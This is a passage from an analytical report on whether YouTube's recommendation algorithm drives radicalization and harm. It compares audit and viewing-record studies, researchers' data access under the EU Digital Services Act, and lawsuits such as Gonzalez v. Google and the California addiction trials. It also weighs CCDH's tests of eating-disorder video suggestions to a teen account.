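The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. Suppose a far-right user would choose far-right videos 30% of the time if he could pick from every video on the site. The recommender could raise the far-right share of his recommendations from 13% to 17% and still show him fewer than he would choose. An audit would report a rise, and a study of viewing records would find that he reaches most of his far-right videos through subscriptions or other websites. This fits Chen's and Hosseinmardi's findings about how viewers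 reach extreme channels.

The later experiment with bots that copied real people supports part of this account, since far-right viewers watched more partisan videos than the bots that followed recommendations. But the gap between people and bots stayed level over 60 videos. It should have narrowed if recommendations had led the bots to steadily more extreme videos, as in the first simulation.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an existence proof, which shows that an explanation is possible without showing that it is correct. They tried only one set of numbers. They also point out that the model would treat any niche subject, such as Japanese carpentry, the same way, so the model doesn't depend on anything special about extremism.

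Their baseline favors the recommender because it assumes that a user without recommendations would choose from the whole catalogue. Daniel can't choose a far-right host he has never heard of, so the recommender might still have increased his far-right viewing compared with what he would have found by himself. The model also keeps users' preferences fixed, which rules out any change in taste or belief. This is the main reason its conclusion is more reassuring than that of DeepMind's model, in which tastes grow with exposure. Real people seem to fall somewhere between the two, since Yu's experiment changed how much news people watched without detectably changing their politics. The recommender in the paradox model records only which videos people watched, so the model can't show whether a system built around watch time would behave differently.

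### Differences in the studies' design

Studies can also disagree because researchers collected different data and counted different things. This table pairs studies that seem to conflict:

| What differed | One study | Another study |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the data | Chaslot, 2016: recommendations led to wild claims about Clinton | Ledwich and Zaitsev, 2019: recommendations favoured mainstream news |
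| Definition of extreme | Haroon and colleagues: 36.1% of accounts came across a "problematic" channel | Chen and colleagues: 6% of people watched an extremist channel |
| Signed in or not | Ledwich and Zaitsev, anonymous: a preference for mainstream and left-leaning channels | Brown and colleagues, signed in: a drift towards moderately conservative videos |
| Average or heaviest viewers | Hosseinmardi and colleagues: no drift towards the far right in the average long session | Chen and colleagues: 0.6% of people accounted for 80% of time on extremist channels |
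| Recommendations or viewing | Faddoul and colleagues: conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of suggestions at their peak | Hosseinmardi and colleagues: far-right channels made up 0.30% of viewing time in 2019 |

The date alone can make a large difference, as the swings in Faddoul's results showed. Researchers who tried to repeat audits of TikTok had to change the design of one study because TikTok was very unlikely still to be recommending videos about an event from a few years earlier (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). A failure to reproduce a result from 2016 is therefore weak evidence that the result was wrong.

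A Joe Rogan interview could count towards Haroon's 36.1% but not towards Chen's 6%. A disagreement over such figures may be about whether Rogan is extreme, which data on recommendations can't settle.

A crawler with no viewing history can't detect whether YouTube treats Republicans and Democrats differently, but unlike a study of signed-in users, it can show what a newcomer sees.

Averages are especially misleading when a few people do most of the viewing. If the seven or so heaviest viewers in Chen's study watched extremist channels for ten hours a week and the other 1,174 watched none, the average would be about three and a half minutes a week, though no participant would have watched that amount.

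Finally, studies that measure recommendations count a suggested video even if nobody watches it. If two of the 20 videos suggested to Daniel are conspiratorial and he clicks on neither, conspiracy videos make up 10% of his recommendations and none of his viewing.

Most of the pairs differ in several ways at once. Faddoul's team studied conspiracy videos and Hosseinmardi's studied far-right channels, so the gap between 10% and 0.30% has more than one cause. Researchers could separate some of these causes by applying both teams' definitions to the same stored recommendations, but they can't recover recommendations that nobody saved.

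### What YouTube lets researchers collect

Researchers get much of their YouTube data through its API, an interface that lets programs request information. Until YouTube removed it in 2023, the API's "related videos" feature gave them a rough idea of what YouTube recommended beside a video. Researchers can still copy web pages automatically, run simulated accounts or ask volunteers to install browser extensions, but these methods are slower and the first may break YouTube's terms.

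Programs can still search for videos through the API, but the results are unreliable. For *Forgetful by Design?* (2025), Rieder, Padilla and Coromina ran 11 searches every week for six months on subjects such as obesity and the war in Ukraine. For the two subjects they charted in detail, a search found about 450 videos from each of the latest 20 days, about 130 from each of the 40 days before that, and 20 or fewer from each earlier day. Most, if not all, of the missing videos were still on YouTube.

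Their search for videos about the June 2024 European Parliament election returned 8,354 results the day after voting ended and 635 ten weeks later. Many of the original results were unrelated to the election, but the number matching election keywords also fell, from 2,105 to 500. The missing videos included some of the most watched. Identical searches a week apart also returned different videos, even for recent days.

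Efstratiou (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, found the same inconsistency in searches about much older events, including the Brexit referendum. He ran them 16 times over 12 weeks. The number of results hardly changed, but for some subjects the first and last sets shared only about 46% of their videos.

These faults make it hard to reconstruct what was on YouTube between 2012 and 2018, since a search for 2016 campaign videos would return only a small and changing sample. They matter less for audits that began with a list of channels, such as Ledwich and Zaitsev's, because requests for particular videos by their ID are much more reliable, as Efstratiou found. Rieder and colleagues suggest that YouTube build a separate search tool for approved researchers, and note that the company has been more helpful to outside researchers than most social media companies. Even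 a perfect search tool would not show who had been offered the videos or who had watched them.

### Europe's right to ask for data

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to some of those records. It applies its strictest rules to platforms that reach at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people. Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that Article 40 covers two kinds of data. Since 2023, platforms have had to give eligible researchers access to data already public on their sites. Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to apply through national regulators for non-public data. In both cases, the research must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections.

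Enforcement of the public-data rule has centred on X (formerly Twitter). In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. X had accepted only 4.7% of researchers' data requests, according to Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give one research group access, and confirmed that researchers can sue over public data in their own countries. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, reports that in July the Commission accepted X's promise to provide free access and let eligible researchers copy public data automatically, but he warns that X's promises may not last. The Berlin court's reasoning could help researchers who want public data from YouTube, but public data doesn't include anyone's viewing history.

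The rule on non-public data matters more to the rabbit-hole dispute, and it is largely untested. Google runs YouTube's European service from Ireland, so requests go to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The regulator assesses the researchers and their project, then sends the company a formal request. The company can ask for changes to the request or challenge it in court. According to *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a briefing by the law firm Matheson from the first half of 2026, the regulator had not yet used this power and had reportedly rejected one application. In September, Bruns (2026) still described Article 40 as helpful but imperfect in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, his notes on a conference talk.

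Money is another obstacle. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a circle in which researchers need data to win grants and need grants to get through the application for data. Even with access, researchers couldn't answer every question. Stravato Emes (2026) points out in *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* that a platform's records show what its system did, but not how this affected people.

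YouTube's records could still help test the claim that people watch more extreme material than they would choose to on their own. Researchers could request the figures needed to compare countries where YouTube introduced its limits on borderline videos at different times. The request would succeed only if YouTube had kept the records and the regulator accepted that a change made years ago bears on current risks.

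## How courts and regulators have judged recommendation harms

Courts and regulators have had to judge YouTube without most of the records that researchers want. The main cases haven't turned on the rabbit-hole thesis, because each law asks a narrower question:

| Law | What someone must prove | Nearest claim in the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| US Antiterrorism Act | The company consciously took part in an act of terrorism | YouTube recommends extreme videos to people who did not seek them |
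| California negligence law | Careless design was a substantial factor in harming a particular user | People watch more than they would by their own choice, whether or not the videos are extreme |
| EU Digital Services Act | The company failed to assess or reduce serious risks from its service | Any of the five, as a risk |
| UK Online Safety Act | The company failed to protect children from certain kinds of harmful video | YouTube recommends harmful videos to people who did not seek them |

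### Gonzalez v. Google

In 2015 ISIS attackers killed Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American, at a Paris bistro. Her family sued Google, arguing that YouTube had helped ISIS recruit by hosting and recommending its videos (Howe, 2023, *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*). The family relied on the Antiterrorism Act, which lets Americans injured by international terrorism sue anyone who aided and abetted it.

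Google could invoke Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act, which generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. The family argued that a recommendation is YouTube's own work. Their lawyer told the Supreme Court that YouTube helps create the thumbnails it uses to suggest videos, according to the Free Speech Project's *Supreme Court sides with Google on terror-related content*.

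A divided appeals court mostly sided with Google in 2021 because YouTube's algorithms treated ISIS videos the same as other videos. The court held that Section 230 did not bar the Gonzalez family's claim that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS, but the family didn't ask the Supreme Court to review that part, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Gonzalez v. Google*.

The Supreme Court decided the case in May 2023, together with Twitter v. Taamneh, in which relatives of another person killed by terrorists had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. In Taamneh, the justices unanimously held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*. It wasn't enough that ISIS used the platforms and the companies did little to stop it. Justice Clarence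 Thomas compared the companies to phone providers, which people wouldn't normally accuse of abetting a drug deal made on a conference call. He called the recommendation algorithms "merely part of that infrastructure" and wrote that they "appear agnostic as to the nature of the content", as quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Twitter v. Taamneh*.

This also disposed of the family's case, *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023). In a short, unsigned opinion quoted by the magazine Reason, the Supreme Court said the family had "little, if any, plausible claim for relief". It sent the case back to the appeals court without deciding whether Section 230 protects recommendations, since a company that hasn't broken the law doesn't need immunity.

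Liability under the Antiterrorism Act depends on what a company knew and did, so even strong evidence for the rabbit-hole thesis might not have helped the family. Even if YouTube's records had shown that it recommended ISIS videos to 1,000 people who had never looked for them, and that ten of those people went on to join ISIS, the family would still have had to show that Google consciously took part in the attack. "Agnostic" describes how a recommender chooses videos, and an agnostic recommender can still be very good at finding recruits because it matches each video with the people most likely to watch it.

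The description also applied only to the recommender as the plaintiffs had presented it. After YouTube limited borderline videos in 2019, its recommender took content into account. Howe quotes a caveat from the Twitter case that other cases with different allegations and records "may lead to different conclusions". But a penalty on extreme videos would probably help YouTube's defence more than hurt it.

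### The California addiction trials

Young people and their families have since sued over the design of social media rather than the videos and posts on it. The Los Angeles Superior Court is handling more than 3,000 such lawsuits, according to Anews' *Meta and Snap face major US legal test* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that features such as autoplay and infinite scroll made them use the platforms compulsively. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the companies' argument that Section 230 bars these claims, and the court chose a few test cases to go to trial first.

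The first case concerned a 20-year-old Californian named Kaley, who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She sued in 2023 over depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving YouTube and Meta, which owns Instagram, as defendants. In March 2026 the jury found that both companies had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms and had failed to warn users of risks they knew about. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days and were not unanimous.

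The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and assigned YouTube 30% of the responsibility. It also found that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud" and added $3 million in punitive damages, including $900,000 against YouTube. YouTube's share of the $6 million total is about $1.8 million.

Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, questioned Cristos Goodrow about the billion-hour target, which YouTube called its "big, hairy, audacious goal". Lanier pointed to internal documents that cited outside research on the harm of watching videos for too long. He also told jurors that Goodrow's pay rose with the company's share price, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction* (2026). Like the accounts that employees gave Bloomberg, the documents are better evidence of what YouTube's managers valued and knew than of how the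 site affected Kaley.

Goodrow replied that YouTube would see endless scrolling as a failure, since it would mean the recommender hadn't quickly found people something to watch. That is a fair point about the home page, but autoplay can keep people watching without scrolling. He also said that YouTube had added viewing timers and reminders to take a break. YouTube's lawyers argued that it is a streaming service, not a social media platform.

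The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in causing Kaley's harm. A substantial factor doesn't have to be the only or main cause. The 30% is YouTube's share of the blame assigned to the two companies and doesn't measure how much of her illness YouTube caused. The reported findings cover the platforms' design and operation as a whole, so they don't show whether YouTube's recommendations did more harm than autoplay or notifications. Kaley's case, like Caleb Cain's, can't show how common such harm is.

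The verdict concerns compulsive use, not radicalization. Kaley didn't claim that YouTube had changed her politics or led her to increasingly extreme videos. A person can watch make-up tutorials for nine hours a day without seeing anything extreme, or adopt a conspiracy theory while watching only two hours a week. The case bears most closely on the claim that optimizing for watch time does harm, because Lanier centred it on YouTube's pursuit of viewing hours. But the harm he had in mind came from the time spent watching.

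Lanier's approach would be hard to adapt to a radicalization case. His team could describe compulsive use without relying on what any video said, which helped keep Section 230 from blocking the case. A plaintiff who blamed YouTube for radicalizing him would have to discuss the videos' content, and YouTube could then argue that he was really suing over what other people had posted.

AP (2026) reported that Kuhl denied the companies' requests for a new trial in June and that YouTube filed a notice of appeal in July, with its full arguments to follow. Both companies had raised Section 230 throughout the trial, so a higher court may still consider how to distinguish a platform's design from its content.

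No other jury has ruled on YouTube in these test cases. *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial* (Patton, 2026) reports that YouTube reached a confidential settlement in June, about a month before the next scheduled trial. YouTube also settled with the two teenagers whose joint trial began with jury selection in late October. That trial ended within days, when Snap, the last defendant, settled too. *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that the next test trials are due to begin in March 2027. YouTube has also reached a tentative agreement to pay thousands of American school districts about $3 billion and add protections for teenagers, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Gândul's Romanian article *YouTube, platforma video deținută de Google*. Google declined to comment.

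Settlements can change what teenagers see even if no one has established how the recommender affects them. Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to nearly every US state and territory, but $5 billion depends on the states reaching similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026) gives daily screen time limits as an example of the changes involved.

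### Duties in Europe and Britain

European regulators can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess the risks they pose to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being. In autumn 2024 the European Commission cited these duties when it asked Google for information about YouTube's recommender. A company must explain itself in response to such a request, but the request is not a finding of fault. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, wrote that December that an earlier request, about minors' health, had not yet led to any enforcement. CCDH's *YouTube’s Anorexia Algorithm* (2024) urged the Commission to go further.

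Britain's Online Safety Act lists kinds of material that platforms must keep from children, including videos that promote eating disorders or self-harm. Since July 2025, platforms have had to apply these protections to the recommendations that children get. Ofcom, which enforces the act, doesn't need to show that a video made a child ill. It criticized YouTube and TikTok in May 2026.

In April 2023 YouTube widened its ban on videos that promote eating disorders or show behaviour that viewers might copy, and it restricted some videos about recovery to adults. It also said it would limit how often American teenagers were recommended videos that idealize particular body weights, because a long run of them may be harmful even if a single one is not.

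### Testing YouTube as a 13-year-old

CCDH tested these promises in the summer of 2024 with a YouTube account registered to a 13-year-old girl in the United States. Its researchers searched for 20 phrases linked to eating disorders and picked 100 videos they judged harmful. They opened each video from the account and recorded the top ten suggestions in Up Next, clearing the history between videos. At least two researchers agreed on how to classify each of the 1,000 suggestions.

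They judged that 344 of the suggested videos broke YouTube's rules on eating disorders. Counting milder videos about eating disorders or weight loss, the total was 638. Fifty involved suicide or self-harm. The group has since repeated the test in other countries:

| Account's location | Year of test or report | Share of suggestions judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2024 | 34% (344 of 1,000) |
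| Ireland | 2025 | 33% (33 of 100) |
| United Kingdom | 2024 | About 1 in 4 |
| United Kingdom | 2026 | About 1 in 10 |

The Irish figures come from CCDH's *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2025), and the British ones from the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, which also reports that the 2026 results were similar in the United States and the EU. CCDH said in 2026 that the share was one in nine, down from one in three in 2024, according to MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026). Because the Irish sample had only 100 suggestions, the true share there could easily have been anywhere from about 24% to 42%. The fall by 2026 is too large for this sampling error to explain.

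CCDH calls its finding a "dangerous rabbit hole", but its researchers looked only one step ahead, so the test can't show whether the suggestions become more harmful as a girl keeps watching. Every test also started from a harmful video. The 34% figure therefore describes what YouTube offers a girl who has opened such a video, not how often she would come across one while watching music or football. Chen's viewing records showed the same pattern for extremist channels.

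Because the researchers cleared the history each time, they also couldn't test YouTube's limit on repeated recommendations, which depends on what a teenager has already seen. The test is much stronger evidence about the ban on harmful videos, because YouTube's rules prohibited those 344 videos from being on the site at all, and it was suggesting them to a child.

In 2026 Google said its commitment to stopping harmful content was "steadfast" and that it had removed the videos CCDH highlighted. In 2024, by contrast, CCDH reported 100 harmful videos through the tools any viewer can use, and two weeks later YouTube had removed 17, restricted one to adults, added a panel of crisis resources to another and done nothing about the other 81.

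### Did the laws cause the fall?

The share of harmful suggestions fell by about two-thirds while the European and British rules were coming into force, but the rules may not have caused the drop. Neither law applies in the United States, yet the share there seems to have fallen at least as far as in Britain. This is evidence against British law being the main cause, but it isn't decisive, because YouTube may have found it simpler to make the same change everywhere. In that case, British law could also have protected American girls.

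YouTube had other reasons to act between the two tests. It was already taking steps against eating-disorder videos when CCDH first tested it, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube has limited eating disorder videos, but there’s more work to do* (2026). It was also facing thousands of American lawsuits, some from teenagers with eating disorders, and CCDH's 2024 report had embarrassed the company. Any of these could have produced the same fall.

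CCDH also has only two measurements for Britain, one before the children's duties took effect and one a year after. These can't show whether the share had been falling by a few points every three months since 2023 or stayed at 25% until July 2025 and then dropped overnight. The starting videos may have differed too, because CCDH found them by searching, and Tubefilter reports changes to eating-disorder search terms.

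Monthly tests in several countries, starting well before the law, would show whether the fall began when the duties did. CCDH could also run the same test with an adult's account. The British duties protect children, so if an account registered to a 30-year-old improved as much as the 13-year-old's, YouTube was probably removing or demoting the videos for everyone. If only the child's account improved, and only in Britain, the law would be the most likely explanation.
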